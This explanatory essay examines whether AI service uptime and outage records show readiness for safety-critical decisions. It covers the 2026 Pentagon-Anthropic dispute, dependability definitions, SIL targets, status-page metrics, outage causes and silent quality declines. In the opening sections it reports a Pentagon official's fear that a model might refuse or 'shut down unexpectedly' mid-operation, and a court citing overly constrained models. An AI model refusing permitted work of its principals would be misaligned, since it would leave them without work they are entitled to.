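# Whether the Operational Reliability of AI Services Shows Readiness for Safety-Critical Decisions

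## What reliability, availability and safety mean

The operational reliability of an AI service is how dependably it runs in use, as shown by its uptime, its outages and the errors its operator records. Companies that offer AI models online, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, publish these figures, and customers compare them. A decision is safety-critical if an error in it can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Examples include choosing a drug dose, shutting down a reactor in an emergency and selecting a military target. People often cite the everyday record of AI services when arguing about whether AI is ready for such decisions. Some argue that outages show it is not, while others argue that smooth service to very many users shows it is.

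### Both arguments in one dispute

Both arguments appeared in early 2026 in connection with the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War. The department had recently opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models. In the Department of War's February press release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, officials counted more than one million users and praised the platform's "proven reliability, evidenced by its 100% uptime since launch". Breaking Defense (2026) reported the claim as 1.1 million users, with no downtime or other major technical glitches. The department went from citing uptime to using the word "trusted", and it called the platform's capabilities "mission-ready", but it did not claim that uptime qualifies a model for lethal decisions.

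The opposite argument followed within weeks. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A few days later, Claude went down worldwide. In *Claude Went Down Today. The Pentagon Wanted It for Autonomous Weapons*, Abyzov, a software developer, took the outage as proof that Amodei was right and argued that if Claude could not handle a spike in traffic, "it should not be making autonomous targeting decisions in a conflict zone". Abyzov's blog post carries no special authority, but it states the argument clearly.

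The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also raised reliability, saying on a podcast that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). He recalled asking, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of the next fight (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A San Francisco judge struck down one designation in August 2026, but in September a Washington appeals court upheld a parallel one by two votes to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

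"Reliable" has at least three meanings in this dispute. In the press release, it means that the servers stayed up. For Michael, it means a supplier that will not withdraw its product and a model that will not refuse an order. Amodei means judgement, since the statement compares autonomous weapons with the critical judgement of trained troops. Abyzov confuses the last meaning with the first when he treats a failure of the web service as confirmation of a claim about judgement. Amodei may well be right about the weapons, but the outage is very weak evidence that he is.

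Neither record comes from the use in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Department of War is not publicly known to have put any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. GenAI.mil is used mostly for office work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists procurement drafts, compliance checklists and summaries of policy documents, and a later department release describes the work as document-heavy and unclassified.

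### Four properties that come apart

Engineers distinguish between reliability, availability and safety, which the debate over AI services conflates. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It defines correct service as behaviour that implements the system's intended function, and a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Availability is readiness for correct service, reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment.

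Availability and reliability sound alike but measure different things. Availability is a share of time:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

Reliability in the strict sense is the probability, R(t), that a system runs from time 0 to time t without failing. A service that drops out for one second in every hour has an availability of 3,599/3,600, or about 99.97%, but it can never complete a two-hour task without interruption. A service that runs for a year and then is down for a month has an availability of about 92%, but a ten-hour task that starts at a random moment while the service is up has roughly a 99.9% chance of finishing without interruption.

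Which measure to use depends on the consequences of failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests availability for airline reservation systems and telephone switches, where the loss grows with the length of the outage. For a system that steers a dangerous process, it suggests the rate of failures over time. For a system that has to act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, it suggests the probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its actual use, where a demand is one occasion on which it has to act or answer. For a system with a natural mission, such as a flight, the chance of completing the mission without failure is a sensible measure. The paper also warns that total downtime can mislead even where availability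 matters. In air traffic control, rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, or than certain kinds of wrong output.

In commercial use, "availability" usually means the share of time in which a service responds when called, and the word has that meaning from here on. This is weaker than the meaning Avižienis and colleagues give it. In their 2004 vocabulary, an outage is any period of incorrect service, including no service at all, so a chatbot that promptly gives wrong answers is in outage even if its dashboard shows 100% availability. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) makes a milder version of the point, calling "AI uptime" too narrow a metric because a service can stay online while its log-in, retrieval or other key functions fail.

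Correctness is whether an output is right for its input, and it is the hardest of the four to define for AI. An engineer can completely specify what a pressure valve must do. In an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), a valve must open in two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for an assistant that takes any question in English, so a person or another system has to judge its answers against a reference. A log of response times and error codes does not contain that judgement.

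Safety concerns consequences. The IEC defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk, which depends as much on a system's surroundings as on the system itself.

Two hypothetical cases show how much these properties can differ. Suppose a hospital's dosing assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, never goes down, and is wrong 5% of the time. Its availability is 100%, but it recommends 50 wrong doses a day. Now suppose the guard on an industrial press cuts the power whenever two of its sensors disagree. This happens ten times a day for six minutes each time, so the press is available about 96% of the time. That would be low for an online service, but the press stays still during each stop and does not injure the operator's hands.

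The first case is realistic. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of leading chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors, and about one in eight quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or invented. The models have changed since then, but such errors still would not count as downtime.

### Silent failures and dangerous failures

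The press guard and the dosing assistant differ in whether anyone can tell that the system has failed and in what the failure can lead to. A loss of service is easy to notice because the screen freezes or an error code comes back. In a silent failure, the system delivers a wrong output with no error signal. A dangerous failure can lead to harm, while a safe failure leaves the system in a safe state. Some losses of service are dangerous and others safe, and the same is true of silent failures.

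| | Safe failure | Dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of service** | A press guard loses power and the press stops | Missile-defence software freezes during an attack |
| **Silent failure** | A false alarm shuts down a healthy reactor | A dosing assistant gives ten times the right dose in its usual format |

The top row shows why outages are ambiguous evidence. Stopping is safe only where a safe state exists and the system can reach it. A press can stop safely, but an aircraft in mid-flight cannot, and neither can a defence against the hypersonic missile in one of Michael's scenarios, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond. Where stopping is unsafe, availability is part of safety, so Michael's worry about software going down is a safety worry. A targeting system fails safely if it goes down before it fires at the wrong people, but not if it goes down while soldiers depend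 on it for protection. Abyzov does not say which of these cases the outage resembles, and without that information an outage is weak evidence either way.

Even in safety engineering, distinguishing harmless failures from dangerous ones takes care. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, imagine a chemical reactor whose sensor briefly reports a temperature spike that never happened. The protective function should open a relief valve but doesn't, and no harm results because the reactor was never in danger. They note that this failure counts against the software under one definition in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, but not under another. Anyone who counts failures in a service record has to decide whether to include such cases, usually without a standard to follow.

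### The numbers that safety engineers aim for

IEC 61508 grades a protective function by its safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability, with SIL 4 the strictest. Each band has one limit on the probability of failure on demand and another on the failure rate per hour. According to guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the first applies to functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and the second to those that act more often or continuously. The per-demand bands below match those in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* and those printed by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, and the upper limits per hour match those in Ladkin and Littlewood.

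| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The last column is the reciprocal of the per-demand figure. In IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years, and a safety function with a risk reduction of 80 lowers that to one about every 800 years. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or brake, so a language model on its own has no SIL.

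Civil aviation has a stricter and better-known target: each catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic failure has a probability of about 0.1 of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They add that the requirement, as it stood in 1993, excluded software faults. The current guidance on the underlying US rule is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

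The availability of AI services is given as a percentage of uptime. The traditional standard for online services is "five nines", or 99.999% uptime, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* (2026) describes this standard as slipping. By comparison, Littlewood and Strigini mention an air traffic control computer that was allowed three seconds of downtime a year.

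Five nines of uptime means that a service fails to respond for a fraction 10⁻⁵ of the time. The table instead gives frequencies of dangerous failures, including those in which the system responds and is wrong. Five nines therefore cannot be matched to the 10⁻⁵ in the table, which appears both as the lower edge of SIL 4 per demand and as the upper edge of SIL 1 per hour.

Accuracy figures come closer, but they lack a term. If *e* is the chance that an answer is wrong and *d* is the share of wrong answers that are dangerous, then

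probability of dangerous failure on demand = *e* × *d*

An assistant that is right 99% of the time has *e* = 0.01. If every error is dangerous, the product is 10⁻², the bottom of the SIL 1 band. If one error in a hundred is dangerous, it is 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3. The published accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the protective function is weak or fairly strong. The number of dangerous errors per hour also depends on how often the assistant answers. If it answers once a minute and one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, it produces 0.006 dangerous errors an hour, 600 times the SIL 1 ceiling for functions in frequent use.

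Some AI researchers now measure these quantities separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but leaves safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good average score.

### The steps from service record to safety-critical use

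Anyone who uses a service record, good or bad, to judge whether an AI service is fit for safety-critical use has to take the following steps, and the argument can fail at any of them.

1. **From logs to dependable running.** Uptime figures depend on what the provider counts as downtime, and for which users.
2. **From dependable running to correct answers.** Silent failures leave no trace in an outage log, so the rate of wrong answers has to come from somewhere else.
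3. **From an average error rate to the errors that matter.** Two systems with the same average can differ in how severe their errors are and in whether the errors repeat.
4. **From a record without dangerous failures to a low probability of them.** How much failure-free use is enough depends on how rare the failures have to be.
5. **From past use to future use.** The inputs may change, and so may the model behind the service.
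6. **From routine cases to high-stakes ones.** Performance on common requests may be better or worse than performance where an error could kill.
7. **From the model to the whole decision system.** Human checks and backup systems can catch a model's errors, or share them.
8. **From the argument to reliance on it.** Certifiers have rules on when past service counts as evidence, and older technologies supply cases in which such evidence held up and cases in which it misled.

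## What uptime and outage records measure

An uptime percentage usually begins as a count of requests. When someone sends ChatGPT or Claude a question, the reply comes back with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed. Codes in the 400s nominally put the fault on the user's side, for instance for sending too many requests. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a study of Microsoft's systems for running AI models, give this formula for their service:

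availability = successful requests / valid requests

A request is valid unless it failed through the client's own fault. The content of the answer appears nowhere in the fraction.

### How failed requests become a percentage

Even counting failures requires judgment, because status codes do not always show correctly whether the client or the server was at fault. On 2 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI made its coding tool, Codex, reject legitimate requests with code 429, which means "too many requests". An automatic count that excludes all codes in the 400s as client errors would have missed those failures. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 serious incidents and found that 26 of them, about one in six, appeared under a code in the 400s. They also describe long requests that the user-facing server reported as timeouts, although the machine behind it finished the job and returned a success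 code.

A status page has to convert failed requests into lost time. In September 2025, GitLab's *Error rate SLO violation for anthropic model inferences in ai-gateway* recorded an Anthropic outage from the customer's side. Errors at GitLab, a platform for software developers, peaked at 17.66% of its requests, so more than four in five still succeeded. If that error rate had lasted an hour, counting the share of requests that failed would give about 11 minutes of lost service. Counting every minute in which any request failed would give 60, and counting only the minutes in which every request failed would give none.

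Averaging also hides differences between customers. OpenAI warns on its status page that it reports availability "at an aggregate level across all tiers, models and error types", and that individual customers may see something different. If a service has four equally busy models and one is down for a full day in 90, the aggregate is 99.72%, but customers who depend on that model get 98.89%, which is four times the downtime. Real outages are also uneven. When OpenAI lost some of its capacity for half an hour on 4 March 2026, some models had much higher error rates than others. On 2 June, some paying customers got slow answers while others could not log in at all. A slow answer still counts as a success, although in an emergency it may be as useless as no answer.

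OpenAI's incident reports suggest that its uptime percentage counts partial failures for less than their full duration. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over the 90 days to 4 September 2026, which comes to about 467 minutes of downtime. But OpenAI (2026) reports that users had trouble for 402 minutes on 23 July, 85 minutes on 25 July and 40 minutes on 14 July, and a routing error on 3 September added another 34. These four incidents alone total 561 minutes, and OpenAI logged about 60 between the start of July and 3 September.

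Three of those four incidents affected Codex users, yet the status page showed 100% uptime for Codex over the same 90 days. A claim of 100% uptime, such as the Department of War's for GenAI.mil, therefore means little without a definition of uptime.

### One service at 99.6% and at 73%

These are the providers' own figures for the 90 days to 4 September 2026, collected by Notebookcheck. Each percentage has been converted into hours of complete outage.

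| Service | Reported uptime | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI's APIs (access for other software) | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| Codex | 100% | none |
| claude.ai | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Claude's API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |
| Claude Cowork | 99.43% | 12.3 hours |

Notebookcheck gives no uptime percentage for Google's Gemini or for Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. ChatGPT's uptime had been higher earlier in the year. OpenAI reported 99.91% for ChatGPT and 99.99% for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026. ChatGPT was down for four times as large a share of the later period.

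The monitoring company Pulsetic reports very different numbers. Its *ChatGPT vs. Claude* defines uptime as the share of time with no incident open on the provider's official status page. Over the 90 days to 24 November 2026, uptime was 73.41% for ChatGPT and 79.85% for Claude, so ChatGPT counted as down for about 24 days.

The two periods overlap by little more than a week, so some of the gap could reflect worse reliability in the autumn, but most of it must come from how downtime is defined. One ChatGPT incident that Pulsetic counts, a delay in delivering data about customers' costs, stayed open for 23 hours and 29 minutes. It caused no conversations to fail, yet it alone adds three times as much "downtime" as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in the whole earlier period. Other entries concern billing errors and a missing Claude add-in for Microsoft 365.

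Incidents also stay open after the problem has ended. OpenAI said the routing error on 3 September lasted 34 minutes, but the incident in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lasted an hour and 57 minutes. The incident was labelled "minor", although Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, received more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT that day. Similarly, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes into an incident that lasted an hour and 18 minutes.

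Changing the definition reverses the ranking. ChatGPT did better than Claude on the providers' figures, but Pulsetic's headline is "Claude wins". Pulsetic's breakdown lists more major incidents for Claude (29) than for ChatGPT (13), and ChatGPT ranks lower because of its 92 minor ones. A company that posts notices about minor problems such as late invoices looks worse on this measure than one that posts nothing, so incident counts partly measure how openly a company reports its problems. The official percentages have the opposite weakness, because the company that has the outage decides how to count it.

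User reports avoid both problems but have others. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* summarises an analysis by the network-measurement company Ookla of 3.7 million US Downdetector reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of reports. Across four AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft's Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

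Growth in the number of users inflates this measure. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, and if its median covers the whole period, those months lower the threshold for counting a later day as bad. Still, ICTbusiness links Claude's bad days to surges in demand, model releases and instability, so growth in complaints alone is unlikely to explain all of them. By contrast, ChatGPT's typical daily number of reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, even though it had more than 900 million weekly users by then. OpenAI's lower uptime figure for the summer came after that improvement, so extrapolating either trend would be rash.

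### What causes outages

The Microsoft study gives the most detailed public breakdown of causes. Ranganathan and colleagues sorted 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 into four classes. When they relabelled a sample of 31 incidents as a check, about 90% of the new labels matched the old ones.

| Class of cause | Incidents | Main faults within the class |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 (60%) | Timeouts 40%, exhausted memory or processors 29%, crashes 12% |
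| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Faulty deployment templates 26%, bad machines 19% |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Wrong or missing request headers 81%, invalid outputs 19% |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Faults during rollouts, badly set alerts, uneven routing of traffic |

Most of the trouble, then, is congestion, in which long requests time out or a burst of traffic uses up the graphics processors. The engineers' responses are consistent with this. In 75 incidents (48%) they only watched until the problem cleared. They changed code or configuration in 44, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, rerouted traffic in seven and deleted the faulty deployment in one. Even so, a quarter of the incidents in May 2025 took longer than about 49 hours to mitigate.

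The sample covers only one company's platform over three months, and the study assigned each incident a single cause even where several contributed. The incidents rank 2 or 2.5 on a severity scale where 0 is the most critical, and 96% of them affected a single endpoint, meaning one address at which a model takes requests. The study therefore provides little evidence about the rare event that takes down a whole service.

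OpenAI's reports describe failures in infrastructure and configuration. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once. On 14 July, a change to OpenAI's routing settings sent too much web traffic to too few machines. On 25 July, an incompatible configuration update broke log-in and other functions. The long disruption of 23 July began when an outside infrastructure provider mishandled maintenance on its network. The provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then caused a second wave of disruption.

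### Whether any of these causes bears on judgement

Almost no outages change the model itself. A timeout, a full memory or a badly routed request leaves the model's weights as they were, so it will answer the next request as well as it would have before. An outage under heavy traffic therefore doesn't show that a model is unfit to choose targets, contrary to Abyzov's argument. More capable models could even fail more often, because people use the models they find most capable more heavily, and heavy use is the main cause of failure in Microsoft's data.

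The invalid outputs are a partial exception, because a serving fault changed what the user received. They make up about 19% of the 25 configuration failures, or roughly five of the 156 incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues give encoding and decoding errors as examples, and also describe malformed speech outputs when the system was under load.

The speech faults were discovered because malformed text made other software fail, which produced an error code. A well-formed wrong answer would not have triggered that alarm. None of the study's four classes covers a model that was running normally but gave a wrong answer, and a log built from alarms and customer complaints could hardly support such a class. Serving faults can also corrupt answers without making other software fail, and service records miss those wrong answers too.

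### From availability to unanswered demands

Where loss of service is itself dangerous, the uptime figure does real work. If demands arrive at random times and the reported downtime is a fair measure of failed requests, then at 99.64% availability

probability that a demand goes unanswered = 1 − 0.9964 = 0.0036

or about 1 in 280. Set against the per-demand bands of IEC 61508, that falls within SIL 2 (10⁻³ to 10⁻²). The 99.4% for claude.ai gives 1 in 167, also in SIL 2, and the 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs gives about 1 in 1,700, in SIL 3. With Pulsetic's 73.41%, more than one demand in four would go unanswered and ChatGPT would miss even SIL 1. These comparisons cover loss of service alone and do not give any of the products a SIL.

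Assuming that demands arrive at random can understate the share that goes unanswered. If outages fall in busy hours, when traffic is twice the average, that share doubles to about 1 in 140. Emergencies make this worse when they send many people to the same service at once.

How long a decision can wait matters just as much. Suppose ChatGPT's 467 minutes of downtime came in outages of 40 minutes each. A decision that can wait half an hour would fail only if it arrived in the first ten minutes of an outage, a chance of about 1 in 1,100. For a decision needed within 90 seconds, as in the Pentagon technology chief's missile scenario, the chance of failure would stay near 1 in 290 because such a short wait makes almost no difference.

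A poor uptime record can rule out a service for urgent decisions where getting no answer is dangerous and nothing else can take over. A service that misses 1 demand in 280 cannot meet a requirement to miss no more than 1 in 1,000, however good its answers are. If any of those three conditions is absent, a poor record does not rule the service out. For example, a radiologist whose AI assistant is down for an hour can read the scans unaided.

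A good record supports much less. Availability limits the share of demands that a service can handle correctly and in time, because an unanswered demand cannot be a correct one, but it guarantees no minimum. If the hypothetical dosing assistant that is wrong 5% of the time had ChatGPT's availability, it would leave 36 of 10,000 questions unanswered and answer about 498 incorrectly. With perfect uptime, it would also answer those 36, and about two of those answers would be wrong.

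### Adding a second provider

The obvious remedy for outages is to sign up with two providers and switch when one fails. If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently, the chance of finding both down would be the product of their separate chances:

0.0036 × 0.006 ≈ 0.00002

The chance that both services are down at once is about 1 in 46,000, which is well inside the SIL 4 band, although each service alone reaches only SIL 2. Over 90 days, that is less than three minutes with neither service available.

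On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a couple of hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three going down at once is unusual. The times below come from the companies' statements in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Notebookcheck's log, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

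| Service | Disruption, Pacific Time | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 to 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | From 6:30 a.m., for about three and a half hours | An outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

For 34 minutes, a customer with both ChatGPT and Claude might have found neither working. That is about 12 times the joint downtime expected in a whole quarter if the two services failed independently. Counting those 34 minutes as a total outage of both services raises the chance of finding both down at a random moment in that quarter to about 1 in 3,800, which is within the SIL 3 range.

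This figure is probably too pessimistic, because many requests still succeeded that morning and because the quarter was chosen for its worst day. One overlap also doesn't disprove independence, since two unrelated services with these records would have 34 minutes of joint downtime about once every three years by chance. Evidence that the outages were linked has to come from what caused them.

Early coverage blamed the outage on a Microsoft data region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's public record. SpaceXAI then apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its machines. About a week later, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, 杨's Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, attributed the outage to construction work that had accidentally disrupted a power transmission line serving the Memphis site. SpaceX said the failure took some Grok models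 offline and also affected customers including Anthropic and Google.

This makes a shared cause likely for Grok and at least part of Claude's trouble, although Anthropic publicly cited only "infrastructure". ChatGPT's failure looks separate. OpenAI attributed it to its own routing error, and Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* puts the first reports of trouble between 6:23 and 7:45 a.m., close enough together that one outage could have contributed to another. Users who leave a failed service can overload its rivals, even if the companies share no equipment. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that this happened.

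Engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure, and it takes very little of it to spoil the calculation. Let *c* be the share of time in which a shared cause takes down both services. When *c* is small, the chance of finding both down is roughly

*c* + (0.0036 × 0.006)

If 5% of ChatGPT's downtime came from causes that also hit Claude, the shared part, *c*, would be 0.00018, eight times the independent term. The shared part would exceed the independent part unless shared causes accounted for less than 0.6% of ChatGPT's downtime, or under three minutes a quarter. Customers can't establish that from a status page. Even a customer who paired Claude with Grok, a competing service, might have depended on a single power line in Memphis for both.

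SpaceX listed Google among the affected customers, but Notebookcheck found no official outage for Gemini that day, which shows that a service can rent from a site that fails and still stay up. A second provider is therefore still worth having, but its value depends on where its machines are and how much spare capacity it has elsewhere. Even an independent provider helps only with outages, because two models that are both running can still give the same wrong answer.

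### What the record shows about the operator

Outage records are better evidence about the company than about its model. Three of the OpenAI failures described above, those of 4 March, 14 July and 25 July, began with the company's own automated actions or changes of settings. They are therefore evidence of how it tests and releases changes, which a customer can reasonably ask about. The reports also show how long recovery takes. OpenAI restored web traffic about 40 minutes after the faulty change of 14 July, but seven weeks later another routing error hit ChatGPT. A careful buyer would want the company to explain whether the two errors had the same cause.

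Records can also show that a service has little backup capacity. 杨, citing The Information's sources, reports that SpaceX's first two AI data centres opened with a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, so a single failure could stop a whole cluster. New managers are now adding spare power and cooling and requiring fuller tests before a site opens.

An outage is harder to interpret when the company does not explain its cause. On 23 November Anthropic announced within eight minutes that it had identified the cause of Claude's errors, but the updates that IsAIDownNow reproduces do not include it. Customers can learn from them that the repair was quick, but not whether the fault is likely to return. OpenAI's fuller reports give critics more to examine, and it would be a mistake to count that against OpenAI when comparing the two companies.

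Outage records also give some indirect evidence about correctness, because poor control over changes can cause both outages and wrong answers. In Microsoft's data, configuration faults caused both failed requests and invalid outputs. If a company's updates repeatedly break log-in, there is some reason to doubt that it would catch an update that makes answers worse.

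## Wrong answers that service records miss

Monitoring software for an online service records processor load, response times and traffic volume, and sends regular test requests to confirm that the service still responds. None of this requires understanding the answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) reproduces an alert from one such monitor at Microsoft. The monitor raises a high-severity alarm when more than 4% of calls have failed over the past 60 minutes, and the failures it lists include timeouts, expired credentials and calls that never reached another component. It does not count a fluent answer that gives the wrong drug dose as a failure, because the answer arrives with a success code.

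Chen and colleagues list three ways to check the answers themselves: ask the model to judge its own output, train a second model on examples that people have labelled, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. They consider none of these cheap or fully effective. A model that produces a wrong dose may also rate it as correct, and asking again does not expose an error that the model repeats every time. Checking models have improved since then, but when one of them passes a wrong answer, that failure also raises no alert.

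### What Microsoft's incident records contain

Chen and colleagues studied incidents logged in Microsoft's internal database from June 2020 to February 2024. For their broad sample, they found hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services by service name or by searching titles for words such as "GPT", and compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. For close reading, they kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed account of the cause, and dropped false alarms. Two researchers labelled each incident's main symptom by hand, with almost perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The results are percentages because company policy kept the actual counts secret.

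| Main symptom | Share of high-severity incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | 49.8% | Trouble across a whole service (27.2%) or in a single interface (22.6%) |
| Deployment failure | 35.7% | Failures to set up computing resources (14.4%) or models (12.0%), or to customise a model (9.3%) |
| Invalid inference | 14.5% | Poor answers (10.7%) and content filters that let harmful text through or block harmless text (3.8%) |

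Invalid inference is the silent failure on this list. Some of its causes were physical, such as faulty graphics processors, which can turn answers into gibberish. In another case, an invalid model went into service and kept answering requests because a software bug suppressed the resulting error message.

Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents in the broad sample, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Monitors found the rest. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for other cloud services. Users, not monitors, often spotted the invalid inferences.

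Wrong answers cannot explain the whole gap, though. Even if invalid inference made up the same 14.5% of the broad sample and people found every case, almost 24 of the 38.3 percentage points would still come from crashes, delays and failed deployments, which a monitor could in principle have caught. Much of the gap therefore looks like the result of immature monitoring and should have narrowed as the products aged, although better monitoring of the same kind would still miss the wrong answers.

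The 14.5% is also not an error rate, because the database does not record the ordinary mistakes of a model that is working normally. It also omits faults that nobody reported, so 38.3% is a share of the incidents Microsoft knew about. The data end in early 2024 and come from one company, whose automatic tools repair some problems before customers notice them. A later Microsoft study by Ranganathan and colleagues found a smaller share of invalid outputs, but this does not demonstrate an improvement, because that study covered different services and sorted incidents by cause.

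Incident counts can also overstate the number of real faults. Of the AI incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Lowering the 4% threshold would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms, which would delay engineers in reaching real faults. AI incidents already took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control as others, partly because a strange output can come from bad hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse, and engineers can rarely tell which from the output alone.

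### Three declines in quality while the service kept running

Companies seldom publish details when answer quality declines. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so in three cases where the service kept responding.

| Decline | Share affected | Time to detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August–September 2025 | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour | About three weeks until a formal investigation | Users |
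| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | No figure published, but the update replaced the previous version throughout ChatGPT | Two days after the full release | Users, and OpenAI staff who were watching their feedback |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | No figure published | More than a week to find the cause of the one outright bug | Users |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* is the fullest account. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was balanced made this far more common, and two days later the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message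 misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, which also offers Claude, the share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Two more faults began in late August, and Anthropic does not say what share of answers either one affected. One put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other, in the software that picks each next word, sometimes discarded the most probable word.

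Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. The word-picking fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic opened the status-page entry *Model output quality* (2025) only in September, after the worst hour had passed. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), a note on a developer's blog, quotes the entry's statement that the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That describes most of August reasonably well, but not the worst hour, when nearly one in six requests was misrouted.

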